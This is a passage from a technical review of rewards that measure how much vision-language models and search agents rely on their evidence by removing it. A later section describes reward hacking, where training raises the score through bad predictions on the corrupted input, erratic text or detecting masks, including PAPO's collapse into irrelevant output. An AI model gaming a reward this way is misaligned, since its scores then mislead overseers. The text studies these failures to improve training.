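The comparison covers one benchmark and doesn't report variation between training runs. Another table in the paper overstates VIGIL's lead over DPO on POPE's random questions. It shows a gain of 5.7 points because it uses DPO's score on the adversarial questions. In the main results, DPO scores 86.2 on the random questions and VIGIL scores 88.5, a gain of 2.3 points.

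### Is a blocked image a normal input?

Xiao and colleagues argue that VIGIL avoids off-distribution input because the encoder never processes a corrupted picture. That is true of the encoder, but the language layers may never have been trained on inputs where the text tokens can't attend to the image tokens.

If no text position can attend to the image in any layer, the image tokens have no effect on the text. The result is exactly the same as deleting the image tokens and leaving the text's position numbers unchanged. The language layers were trained on huge amounts of text without images, so this input mostly resembles their training data. The exceptions are the gap in the position numbers, a question about a picture that isn't there, and probably the special tokens that some models place around an image, since VIGIL blocks only the image tokens themselves.

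Partial blocking removes the image's influence less completely. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) blocks access to the image only for positions from the start of the answer onwards. The question's tokens retain any image information they absorbed earlier, so that information can still affect the answer indirectly.

Blocking selected image tokens can also do unexpected damage. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) blocked tokens whose keys, the vectors that attention matches against, hardly vary from one picture to another. Blocking them in the early layers lowered Qwen2.5-VL's POPE score from 87.9 to 69.1 and LLaVA-OneVision's from 78.1 to 65.1, while blocking them in the late layers raised both scores slightly. These tokens may still pass on some information about the picture, but the early-layer drop suggests that the model also needs them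 for something other than the picture's content. A reward computed by blocking one region's tokens could include that kind of damage in its score. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions more generally that blocking a path measures how much the model degrades, not whether it normally uses that path.

VIGIL's text-only tests suggest little loss of general ability. Accuracy went from 74.8% to 74.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 91.3% to 91.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both changes are within the variation between three random seeds. But these questions don't refer to a picture, so they can't show whether the model still makes sensible guesses about image questions, where VIGIL penalises its confidence.

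The statistics for the blind state are more worrying. On the questions that depend most on the image, the average entropy of the blind predictions rose from 0.45 after supervised training alone to 1.88 after VIGIL, and the average dependence score rose from 1.2 to 7.2. Xiao and colleagues take this as proof that the answers causally depend on the image.

However, with a fair absent state, the average score is the mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of the absent-state prediction. If both figures cover the same answers and the model wrote them, a score of 7.2 with an entropy of 1.88 must include absent-state error. The supervised model's score also exceeds the limit, but by much less. The limit doesn't apply if the entropy is per token and the score is for a whole response.

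### What researchers learned from disabling parts of a model

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they disable a component of a network to measure its importance. They have to replace the component's output with some value, and their choice affects how important the component appears.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One adds strong random noise to the internal vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", and the other replaces the name with "The Colosseum". They restored one component at a time to its original state and measured how far the model's prediction of "Paris" recovered. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped names. On another task, the two corruptions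 picked out different components. With noise, one component that earlier work had found helpful looked harmful.

They suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that noise puts the model off-distribution, and they recommend swapping. Swapping has a drawback for a reward, because the Colosseum prompt supports "Rome" rather than leaving the city open.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a component's value. "Deletion" removes information that the model needs, while "spoofing" inserts false or incoherent information. They reduce spoofing by searching for the constant $a^*$ that does the least harm:

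$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the original model's prediction for input $X$, $\mathcal{M}(X,a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. No constant contains information about $X$, so if one constant causes more loss than another, the extra loss is spoofing. For the median component in a test on GPT-2 small, the best constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zeros caused, so nearly nine tenths of the component's apparent importance under zeros was an artifact of the zeros.

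The same search would work for an image reward. With KL divergence as the loss, it finds the constant that minimises the average dependence score. A designer could freeze the model, learn one set of substitute image tokens over the whole dataset, and use it as the absent state. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark that uses the method, starts each constant at the component's average value and trains it for at most 1,000 steps with 20 examples per step, so the search should need only modest compute. The scores would still contain some error if every constant misleads the model a little. The substitute tokens would also need refitting as the policy changed, as a surrogate scorer would. VIGIL's comparison doesn't include a learned blank, which seems the obvious next candidate.

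### What models do when no image is supplied

Leaving the image out takes no editing, but the result depends on how the model reacts. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent leading models of late 2025 200 questions about pictures without attaching any. Each model confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate was 90–100% for most models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a Texas licence plate number. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage.

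*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% among 14 models on a larger set of questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models with black and wrong pictures. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are the most useful here, because several reward methods train that model. It answered as if the picture supported the question 73.9% of the time with a black image, 37.5% with a wrong picture of the same kind and 23.7% with a picture of another kind. An AI judge produced these figures, and a check against human labels suggests they are somewhat too high.

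A model without a picture may therefore guess, refuse or answer about an imagined picture. The table shows how each response affects the scores for the green apple. With the photograph, the model gives "green" a probability of 0.8 and "red" 0.1. The probabilities without the photograph are invented.

| Without the photograph, the model | "Green" | "Red" | Score of "green" | Score of "red" | KL divergence |
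|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from what apples usually look like | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.08 | −2.08 | 1.46 |
| Guesses cautiously | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.58 | −1.50 | 0.31 |
| Commits to an imagined red apple | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.38 | −2.28 | 3.51 |
| Refuses 95% of the time | 0.005 | 0.04 | 5.08 | 0.92 | 4.45 |

Refusal adds log 20, or about 3.00, to the score of every answer. Even "red" gets a positive score, although the photograph contradicts it. As with the all-black canvas, a model could get this increase just by detecting that a picture is present. In a long response, most of the increase falls on the first few tokens, because a refusal becomes unlikely once an answer has begun. Subtracting the group average in GRPO removes the increase if all the responses start in a similar way.

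Oddly, the mirage that makes a model unsafe to deploy can make it a better scorer. Ahmed and colleagues describe mirages as the result of filling in the missing picture:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat p(v \mid q)\, dv$$

where $\hat p(v \mid q)$ is how likely the model's training makes picture $v$ for question $q$. If those probabilities match the reward's dataset, this is the fair average. The trouble starts when the model commits to the single most likely picture, as in the table's third row, or when its imagined pictures are unrepresentative. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, and diseases greatly outnumbered normal results. On a dataset of mostly healthy patients, a reward using that absent state would overstate the image's contribution to every "normal" answer.

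When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left out the image and said nothing. They think an explicit request to guess makes the model more conservative. Accuracy isn't the same as a correct average prediction, but the result suggests that the instruction makes the model ignore information in the question that a fair absent state should use.

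### Comparing images with one another

Ahmed and colleagues also tried a training loss that includes a blank image, only for the blank to cancel out. They defined an image's advantage $\mathcal{A}(v)$ as the dependence score of the correct answer $a$, with the blank as the absent state. The loss then favours the correct image $v_0$ over four wrong ones:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathcal{A}(v_0)}}{\sum_k e^{\mathcal{A}(v_k)}} = -\log \frac{p(a \mid q, v_0)}{\sum_k p(a \mid q, v_k)}$$

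The blank-image probability appears in every term on the left, so it cancels on the right. Training teaches the model only which picture best supports the answer.

After 300 steps, the average advantage on 64 training questions rose from 4.96 to 12.05 nats, but the model still answered without expressing doubt on 71.8% of blank and wrong images, down from 75.9%. A dependence score can therefore more than double while the model's behaviour without valid evidence hardly changes.

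The size of the increase is suspicious too. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so better predictions with the correct image could explain the whole gain only if the model had originally given the correct answers a typical probability of 1 in 1,200 or less with that image. Otherwise, the blank-image predictions must have got worse as a side effect, although no gradient was applied to them directly.

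### Missing evidence and contrary evidence

A realistic substitute image can leave the answer open or support a different one. Suppose a model is asked "What colour is the apple?" about a photograph of a green apple. To measure what the photograph contributes, a designer could hide the apple behind a paper bag. Recolouring the apple red would instead give the model evidence against "green".

The score still splits into a fair part and a remainder, but here the remainder measures how strongly the substitute contradicts the answer. If the recoloured picture gives "green" a probability of 0.01, the score is 4.38, of which 2.08 comes from the original photograph and 2.30 from the recolouring. The model has made no mistake, since it correctly read a picture of a red apple.

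Swapping one ordinary picture for another that contradicts it is still a good way to test whether a model reads the image, but it doesn't accurately measure how much information the model gets from it. In the earlier yes-or-no example, always swapping the two images gives the grounded model an average score of 1.76 nats, almost five times the 0.368 nats of information in the picture. A model that ignores the image makes the same prediction for both pictures and scores zero. Using an unrelated picture adds the further problems that probably hurt the mismatched-image run in Feng's comparison.

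Deleting the object isn't always neutral either. With the apple gone, "green" becomes unlikely because the question no longer makes sense, not because the colour is unknown. If the question is whether an apple is present, deleting it changes the correct answer to "no".

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

An edited picture often has its own correct response, such as "there is nothing here" or "unknown". A designer can reward that response directly instead of rewarding a change in probability.

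Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026), in *CFCamo*, do this for finding camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. Standard training pictures for this task always contain a target, so a model can learn to draw a box every time. They used an editing model called ObjectClear to remove the target from 4,040 pictures and fill in the background. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the pairs. For each pair, the model should draw a box on the original and abstain on the edited version. The paired part of the reward is

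$$R = D_o - D_c + 2(A_c - A_o) + D_o A_c$$

where $D$ is 1 if the model draws a box, $A$ is 1 if it abstains, and the subscripts $o$ and $c$ stand for the original and the edited (counterfactual) picture.

| Original picture | Edited picture | Paired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Abstains | 4 |
| Box | Box | 0 |
| Abstains | Abstains | 0 |
| Abstains | Box | −3 |

Neither fixed habit earns anything from this part, though a separate term rewards accurate boxes on the original pictures. The paired reward is also capped. Bad predictions on the edited picture lower this reward but can raise a dependence score.

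The trained model got both halves of a pair right in 80.0%, 90.8% and 87.7% of cases on three test sets, compared with 60.8%, 85.5% and 64.6% for the original model. A version trained only on the original pictures got 5.2%, 2.6% and 1.4%, because it had learned to draw a box almost every time. It still did about as well as the full method on the standard benchmarks, where every picture has a target. This is strong evidence that a model can score well when the target is present and still fail almost every time the target is absent.

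The experiment doesn't show that pairing itself is necessary, because the weaker version had no edited pictures. A fairer comparison would use the same edited pictures but reward each one separately.

Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, apply a similar idea to general questions about images, with masks instead of realistic edits. Training uses three versions of each example:

- the original picture, for which the model should give the correct answer;
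- the picture with the relevant regions masked, for which it should answer "unknown";
- the picture with irrelevant regions masked, for which it should still give the correct answer.

The third version stops the model from treating any mask as a signal to say "unknown". When the evidence is hidden, the reward penalises any concrete answer, and the correct answer most, since the model must have guessed it. Another term rewards the model for marking the relevant regions with boxes.

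On 1,500 questions for which people had marked the evidence, the trained model abstained 64.1% of the time when the evidence was masked and 61.4% when the whole picture was replaced with a different one. The best comparison model abstained 46.1% and 46.3% of the time. The result for replaced pictures matters more because they contain no mask, so the model can't have learned only to react to masks. Accuracy on the original pictures rose from 52.5% for the base model to 60.8% for the trained model. Reinforcement learning without the abstention and region rewards reached 56.8%, but Xu and colleagues removed both rewards together, so the separate effect of rewarding abstention is unknown.

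Rewarding abstention can make a model too cautious. Ahmed and colleagues used supervised examples to train models to decline when shown black pictures or two kinds of wrong picture. Averaged over four runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black pictures but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong pictures of the same kind. The model also declined 14.8% of valid questions, up from 2.6%, with individual runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%.

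Their ablation also shows that a model can learn to recognize one kind of missing evidence without recognizing another. Training on valid and black pictures eliminated mirages on black pictures, but the model still answered 91.6% of questions about wrong pictures. A reward that uses only a black canvas may likewise teach the model little about other kinds of missing evidence.

Training a model to abstain when an input is absent also makes that absent state unsuitable for measuring how much its answers depend on the input. If the model declines almost every question about a black picture, nearly every answer gets a high score, as in the table's last row.

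### The costs of a realistic edit

Editing a picture requires an editing model, and any traces it leaves can become a clue that the target is missing. CFCamo used ObjectClear for both the training and the test pictures, so the model could have learned to recognise ObjectClear's edits instead of looking for an animal. The results don't rule this out. A simple check would be to edit a patch of background and leave the animal in place. If the model then abstains, it is reacting to the edit. DeFacto's masks over irrelevant regions serve the same purpose. Ordinary photographs without a target would test for the opposite error, where the model fails to abstain because there are no traces of editing.

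Removing evidence also requires identifying it. CFCamo's source datasets already had outlines of each target. DeFacto uses one model to list the things a question mentions, then an object detector and a text reader to find them. If a price appears twice on a receipt and the detector finds only one copy, a model that correctly reads the other copy receives the largest penalty, because the reward counts its answer as a lucky guess.

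Borrowed pictures avoid the drawbacks of editing, and they may not need to be chosen carefully. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, random wrong pictures reduced mirages about as well as pictures selected by domain. A borrowed picture may happen to answer the question too, but an audit of 3,000 training pairs found only two likely cases. Responses were harder to judge with wrong pictures of the same kind than with blank ones. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to the wrong pictures, compared with 13 of 140 responses to the blank ones.

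## Removing text evidence: cited passages and context

Removing evidence from text doesn't require an editing model. If you delete one sentence from a news article, the rest usually still reads naturally, and language models train on text of every length. Single words are harder to remove because the remaining words seldom form normal sentences. Removing whole sentences or passages can therefore avoid much of the off-distribution problem, though the fluent text that remains can still mislead the model.

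### Deleting, masking and replacing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens from a text classifier's input:

- blocking attention to the removed tokens;
- replacing them with the mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word;
- deleting them and closing the gap;
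- replacing their internal vectors with zeros;
- averaging the predictions over substitutes proposed by a language model.

They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, with ten random seeds each. They then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens by each method and measured how much accuracy fell. They took a smaller fall as a sign that the altered input was closer to what the model was trained on.

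Blocked attention and the mask token did best. The largest lead that the better of the two had over the third-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the model and task. Deletion fell up to 4.7 points behind blocked attention in one comparison, and zeros fell up to 10.5 points behind the mask token in another. Averaging over substitutes, which approximates the conditional average, was regularly more than ten points behind the best method. The substitutes were probably poor, because a language model has little context when most of a sentence is missing.

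These results are only weak evidence against deleting whole sentences. Random deletion within a sentence can reverse its meaning, as when "not" disappears from "the film was not good". Closing the gap also hides where the missing words were, so part of the extra fall may come from losing that information. The mask token's success may not carry over to current chat models, because BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in masked words, while most chat models were trained to predict the next word and have no such token.

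A placeholder that never appeared in training causes a more basic problem, because no training example has shaped the model's prediction for it. Hase and colleagues describe a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. If an explanation method replaces the word with a mask token, it compares the model's prediction for the word with its prediction for the token. The prediction for the token depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights, and it affects every score.

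Their remedy was to add a reduced copy of every training example, with the correct label and only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. This cost 0.7 points of accuracy on complete inputs, averaged over six datasets. Accuracy on reduced inputs improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost vanished. The choice of replacement therefore matters most for a model that has never trained on reduced text. (The same training also lowered many of the scores that the explanations received.)

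### Two questions about a piece of evidence

The standard removal scores for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the snippets that support each answer. Let $x$ be the input, $r$ the snippet that a model offers as its reason, and $m(x)_j$ the probability of the answer $j$ that the model originally chose. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

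$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability falls when the snippet is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the snippet is kept, so lower is better.

DeYoung and colleagues also report both scores for randomly chosen tokens, and a comprehensiveness score means little without that comparison. On a dataset of short sentence pairs, random tokens scored 0.081 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.437 for tokens chosen by LIME, an attribution method. Some of the 0.081 reflects lost information, because random tokens sometimes include important words, and some reflects damage to the sentence.

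LIME deletes many random subsets of the input and fits a simple model to the results. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to text that a language model writes from a set of documents. It deletes each sentence of the documents with probability one half and computes the model's probability of giving the original response from the remaining text. It repeats this, typically 32 times, and fits a weighted sum to the log-odds of the response, with one weight per sentence. A penalty pushes most weights to zero. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much.

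The weights show which sentences led the model to write a statement, whether or not those sentences support it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence should still get a high weight. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the documents and the model followed them, the planted text had the highest weight more than 95% of the time. The drawback is that attributing a response takes about 32 times as much computation as writing it.

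### SelfCite

SelfCite needs far fewer deletions because it scores citations that a model has already proposed. The model writes a statement $r$ and cites a set of sentences $E$ from the context $C$. Chuang and colleagues define a necessity score and a sufficiency score:

$$\text{necessity} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

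The question and the earlier part of the response stay in place throughout. These are ERASER's measures on a logarithmic scale, with the sign of sufficiency reversed so that higher is better for both. The reward is their sum, in which the full-context terms cancel:

$$R = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The reward therefore compares two reduced contexts, one with only the cited sentences and one with everything else.

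Adding a sentence to the citation moves it from the second context to the first. Both terms improve if the sentence helps, and neither changes much if it is irrelevant. The reward therefore doesn't penalise useless citations, and citing the entire context would often score close to the maximum. To prevent this, SelfCite rejects citations longer than 384 tokens unless they consist of a single sentence.

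Chuang and colleagues use the reward in two ways. First, the model proposes ten citations for each statement, of which fewer than five are distinct on average, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Second, they train the model on about 2,000 documents to prefer responses with the chosen citations over its original responses, using SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

They tested both on LongBench-Cite, where GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement and whether each citation is relevant. An 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to cite scored 73.8. Choosing among ten citations raised this to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. Training hardly changed answer quality (69.6 before, 69.8 after). ContextCite, using a model without citation training, reached 64.3 with 32 deletions and 68.9 with 256.

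The following results for HotpotQA, one of the five test sets, separate the two parts of the reward.

| Citation chosen | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary choice | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| Longest of ten | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 |
| Highest necessity | 65.6 | 78.1 | 66.6 |
| Highest sufficiency | 66.2 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Highest sum | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 |

This is better evidence than most of the image experiments offer, because the judge doesn't delete any text. The benchmark measures whether a sentence supports the statement, while the reward measures whether it makes the model more likely to write the statement. These can differ, but here the reward clearly helps to find supporting sentences.

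The chosen citations were slightly longer than the original ones, so the model learned to produce longer citations. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences. The trained model scored 71.5 on HotpotQA with padding and 60.5 without it, which was below the score before training. Without padding, the average citation also grew from 105.7 to 152.9 tokens. Even with padding, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 led to citations averaging 195.2 tokens and a score of only 64.4.

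### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose a town history mentions twice that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model writes "The bridge dates from 1932". Suppose also that the statement has a probability of 0.9 if at least one passage is present and 0.05 if both are removed (the numbers are invented).

| Citation | Necessity | Sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two passages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
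| Both passages | 2.89 | 0 | 2.89 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0 | −2.89 | −2.89 |

A reward based only on necessity can't distinguish a correct citation from an unrelated one, because deleting either changes nothing. The sufficiency score does distinguish them. The correct citation's total is still zero, but it would have been 2.89 if the history had mentioned the date only once.

This does little harm in SelfCite, which compares citations only for the same statement. It would matter more in a reward that compares whole responses, since a model could raise its reward by choosing facts that appear only once in the documents. News reports and encyclopedias tend to repeat their most important facts, so such a reward would favour minor details.

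Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite to become less reliable when many sentences carry the same information. With two copies, it should still do fairly well. Half of the random deletions that remove one copy also remove the other, so each copy gets about half of their joint effect. With five copies, only one in 16 of the deletions that remove one copy also remove the other four, so each copy gets about a sixteenth of the joint effect. The penalty on weights may then reduce each copy's weight to zero.

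The second copy can also be in the response. If the model has just written that someone was born in 1990, its next statement, that he is 34, follows from the first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that their method might then find no source for the age, even though the documents support it. SelfCite also keeps the earlier statements in the model's input, so a correct citation for the age would score low on necessity.

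### When a deletion changes the remaining text

In another of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the context says that John lives in Boston, then that Charlie lives in New York, and then "He sometimes visits San Francisco". If you delete the sentence about Charlie, the remaining text is still fluent, but it now says that John visits San Francisco.

Suppose the model has written "Charlie, a New Yorker, sometimes visits San Francisco" and cites the sentence about Charlie. Again the probabilities are invented.

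| Second sentence of the context | Probability of the statement | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie lives in New York | 0.6 | – |
| Charlie lives somewhere | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| Deleted | 0.001 | 6.40 |

The middle row removes the fact about New York but keeps the name, so its score of 3.00 measures what the fact contributed. Deletion adds another 3.40, more than doubling the score, because it makes "he" refer to the wrong man in a sentence that was meant to stay intact. As with the recoloured apple, the input meant to lack evidence contains contrary evidence.

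Sufficiency scores are probably more vulnerable to this problem, because they are computed with almost all of the context removed. If the response says only that Charlie sometimes visits San Francisco, the third sentence is a reasonable citation. But without the other sentences, it's unclear who "he" is, so a correct citation looks insufficient.

Replacing pronouns with names before computing the score would fix this example, and removing whole paragraphs would make such breaks rarer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention using placeholders instead of deleting text. A placeholder such as "one sentence omitted" would show that "he" may refer to someone else, but it would make the input less natural.

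### Rewards for retrieved documents

A search agent is a model that writes search queries, reads the returned passages and searches again if necessary before answering. Several rewards from 2026 score its searches by removing the results, but differ in what replaces them.

In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) replace the retrieved documents with documents from other questions. Their score is the log-probability of the correct answer with the real documents, minus its average log-probability over three random replacements. Training adds this score to the update for the words of the search query. They compare several absent states on a 3-billion-parameter model by the share of exactly correct answers across seven question-answering benchmarks.

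| Absent state | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Random documents, with a matching random summary | 43.0% |
| Random documents, original summary kept | 42.8% |
| Lowest-ranked results for the same query | 41.4% |
| Nothing | 40.3% |
| No such reward | 40.3% |

Deletion worked no better than having no reward. Liang and colleagues attribute this to length, since an empty context differs from a full one in length as well as content. This kind of error is probably more harmful with their reward because they add the score to the advantage without subtracting a group average. Anything that shifts every score up or down therefore encourages or discourages searching in general.

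Borrowed evidence did best here, although a mismatched image was the worst corruption in Feng's experiment. One possible reason is that search agents routinely get useless results, whereas a question about a triangle rarely comes with a bar chart. Another is that IG-Search scores only the correct answer, so words that merely fit the topic can't receive large scores.

The second row of the table is puzzling because replacing only the documents worked almost as well as replacing both the documents and the summaries. The model summarises the documents after each search, and another part of the reward encourages it to include the correct answer in the summary. If only the documents change, the answer often remains in the context, as with the two passages about the bridge. Most scores for successful searches should then be close to zero, and the method ignores scores between −0.5 and 0.5. So either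 the model makes little use of its own summaries, or the benefit depends less on accurate scores than the rest of the table suggests.

Relevant documents can lower the score. For a question about the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, the retrieved text mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The model could already answer correctly without the text, and the extra date made it slightly less confident than random documents did, so a good query scored −0.24.

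Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, keep the retrieved passage in place and block attention to it. They score the model's next reasoning and query instead of the correct answer. No other text comes between the passage and the scored words, so, as in VIGIL, blocking attention has the same effect as deleting the passage without renumbering the positions after it. The input's length doesn't change, but passages from earlier searches remain visible, so a fact already found in one of them still adds nothing to the reward. Words that follow a quotation from the passage also get less reward, as do tokens that follow a description of a diagram.

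*LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) replaces a whole search turn, including the query and its results, with a fixed placeholder, keeps all later turns in place, and measures the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. An earlier method, IGPO, compares the context just before a turn with the context just after it. The example below shows how the choice between these methods affects the credit for two searches. In the example, the answer has a probability of 0.9 when the agent has what it needs and 0.05 otherwise.

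| Method | Both searches find the same fact | The answer needs both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after each turn | 2.89 and 0 | 0 and 2.89 |
| Remove one turn from the finished search | 0 and 0 | 2.89 and 2.89 |
| Average over random subsets | 1.45 and 1.45 | 1.45 and 1.45 |

Removing one turn at a time works well when an answer combines several facts, which is the case Zhu and colleagues had in mind. They acknowledge that their score doesn't model interactions between turns. When two searches return the same fact, the score gives neither search any credit. Averaging over subsets, as ContextCite does, handles both cases sensibly but requires more passes through the model.

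On the same seven benchmarks, IGPO averaged 27.3% and LOTAPO 32.6%. Most of the gain requires both LOTAPO's absent state and its filter, which discards a turn's score if subtracting the group average changes its sign. LOTAPO without the filter reached only 28.5%, and IGPO with the filter reached 28.2%. The filter makes the zero point of the score important. If the placeholder lowers the answer's probability whatever it replaces, almost every score is positive before the subtraction, so the filter removes almost every penalty.

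For some purposes, a score of zero for repeated evidence is right. *Dr. Free* (2026) describes a reward for a model that writes practice questions for search agents, where a good question should require several passages. The reward is the log-likelihood of the answer with all the passages, minus the highest log-likelihood from any shortcut, such as no passages or one passage alone. A question that a single passage answers therefore earns nothing, however much that passage helps.

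### Rewards for reasoning steps

A retrieved passage can supply facts the model doesn't know, whereas a reasoning step usually follows from material still in the prompt, so the model may be able to work it out again if the step is deleted. Later steps also often repeat its result. Suppose a model calculates 12 × 7 + 6 by writing "12 × 7 = 84" and then "84 + 6 = 90". Deleting the first step changes almost nothing, because the second still contains 84 and 90.

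*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids the repetition by scoring each step before the later ones appear. The absent state is the reasoning up to that step, and the reward is the gain in the correct answer's average log-probability when the step is added. If a step adds no new information, the reward is zero. As in the search example, this before-and-after comparison gives too little credit to a step that is useful only in combination with a later one.

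*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a step's necessity by replacing it with an incorrect version. If the first step becomes "12 × 7 = 74", a model that relies on it will answer 80. This tests whether the model follows its own reasoning, but the wrong step is contrary evidence, so the necessity score will usually be higher than if the step were missing.

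Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, trained small models to answer questions about videos and tried several rewards for the reasoning itself, including one for step necessity. None of these rewards changed accuracy or grounding by more than the variation between random seeds. Each reasoning step in their format lists the earlier steps it depends on, so a designer could use these lists to delete a step together with everything built on it, which would also remove the repeated 84.

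## How training exploits the absent state, and how it shows

The errors discussed so far exist before training begins. Training on a dependence score can enlarge them, because a model can raise the score in at least four ways without using its evidence any better.

| What the model learns | Why the score rises | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| To predict badly without the evidence | The same answer becomes less likely in the absent state | The answer's log-probability falls in the absent state but not with the evidence |
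| To write erratic text | The two predictions disagree about unpredictable tokens | Irrelevant words, rising entropy |
| To recognise the corruption | The model changes its prediction whenever it detects a mask | Only on corrupted inputs |
| To overreact to any change in the input | A mask is one such change | Predictions shift under noise too faint to see |

### How PAPO collapses

PAPO's failures are the best documented. Its KL term has no upper limit, so a large weight can make it count for more than correct answers. Wang and colleagues tried four weights on the 3-billion-parameter model.

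| Weight on the KL term | General benchmarks | Vision-dependent benchmarks | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 51.9% | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| 0.005 | 52.4% | 43.7% | 48.6% |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% |
| 0.02 | 53.4% | 45.6% | 49.9% |
| 0.04 | 31.2% | 38.3% | 34.4% |

Accuracy rises steadily as the weight increases to 0.02, then drops by more than 15 points when the weight doubles. A designer who keeps raising the weight while accuracy improves can't predict this drop from the benchmark results.

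The 7-billion-parameter model is more sensitive. It collapses at a weight of 0.02 unless training includes an extra safeguard, but not at 0.01. GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model also helps prevent collapse. Without it, the model collapses at 0.02 even with the entropy penalties described below, and 0.01 is safe only with them. Masking the whole image makes collapse come sooner, probably because a black canvas produces a larger divergence than a partly masked image, so the same weight has a stronger effect.

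Wang and colleagues compared a collapsed 7-billion-parameter model with one trained by ordinary GRPO on geometry problems. The collapsed model often began with the problem and then drifted into irrelevant words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated how much each response tried to solve the problem, regardless of whether it was correct, and the collapsed model's average rating was about 18% lower. The collapsed model's KL divergence also varied more from token to token, with 8.4 times the variance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to raise the KL term by writing unpredictable text.

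Here the model's ordinary answers broke down too, whereas in the apple example only the masked predictions get worse.

The way PAPO estimates the divergence may have contributed. It doesn't sum over the whole vocabulary but scores each written token as

$$r - \log r - 1$$

where $r$ is the token's probability with the original image divided by its probability with the masked one. The standard estimator, which RVCO uses, has the ratio the other way up, and only that version averages to the KL divergence. For the apple, the printed version averages 4.06 instead of 1.46. The gap widens quickly. A token that is 1,000 times as likely with the picture adds 5.9 under the standard version and 992 under the printed one. If the program follows the printed formula and doesn't cap the result, the pull on that token at a weight of 0.02 is more than ten times the pull of a correct answer with an advantage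 of 1.73.

### Early signs and remedies

Wang and colleagues saw a growing share of tokens exceed the upper limit that GRPO places on each update, both before and during collapse. Entropy rose for both the original and the masked image, and the KL term dropped sharply. The drop is odd because training maximises the KL divergence. The plot probably shows the loss, which is the divergence with a minus sign, and this would mean the divergence rose sharply. Anyone monitoring a run should check the sign of the logged value and treat an abrupt change in either direction as a warning.

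Rising entropy doesn't prove that the model is exploiting the score. The 7-billion-parameter DAPO run collapsed without any removal-based term, and an entropy penalty delayed that collapse as well.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. One PAPO run with weak entropy penalties collapsed late in training but still averaged 59.4%, compared with 58.8% for GRPO. Its average was higher only because it scored 92.5% on the counting benchmark, where GRPO scored 73.9%. It scored lower than GRPO on seven of the other eight benchmarks, and its average across those eight was 55.2%, compared with 56.9% for GRPO.

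Wang and colleagues tested four remedies on the 7-billion-parameter model at a weight of 0.02.

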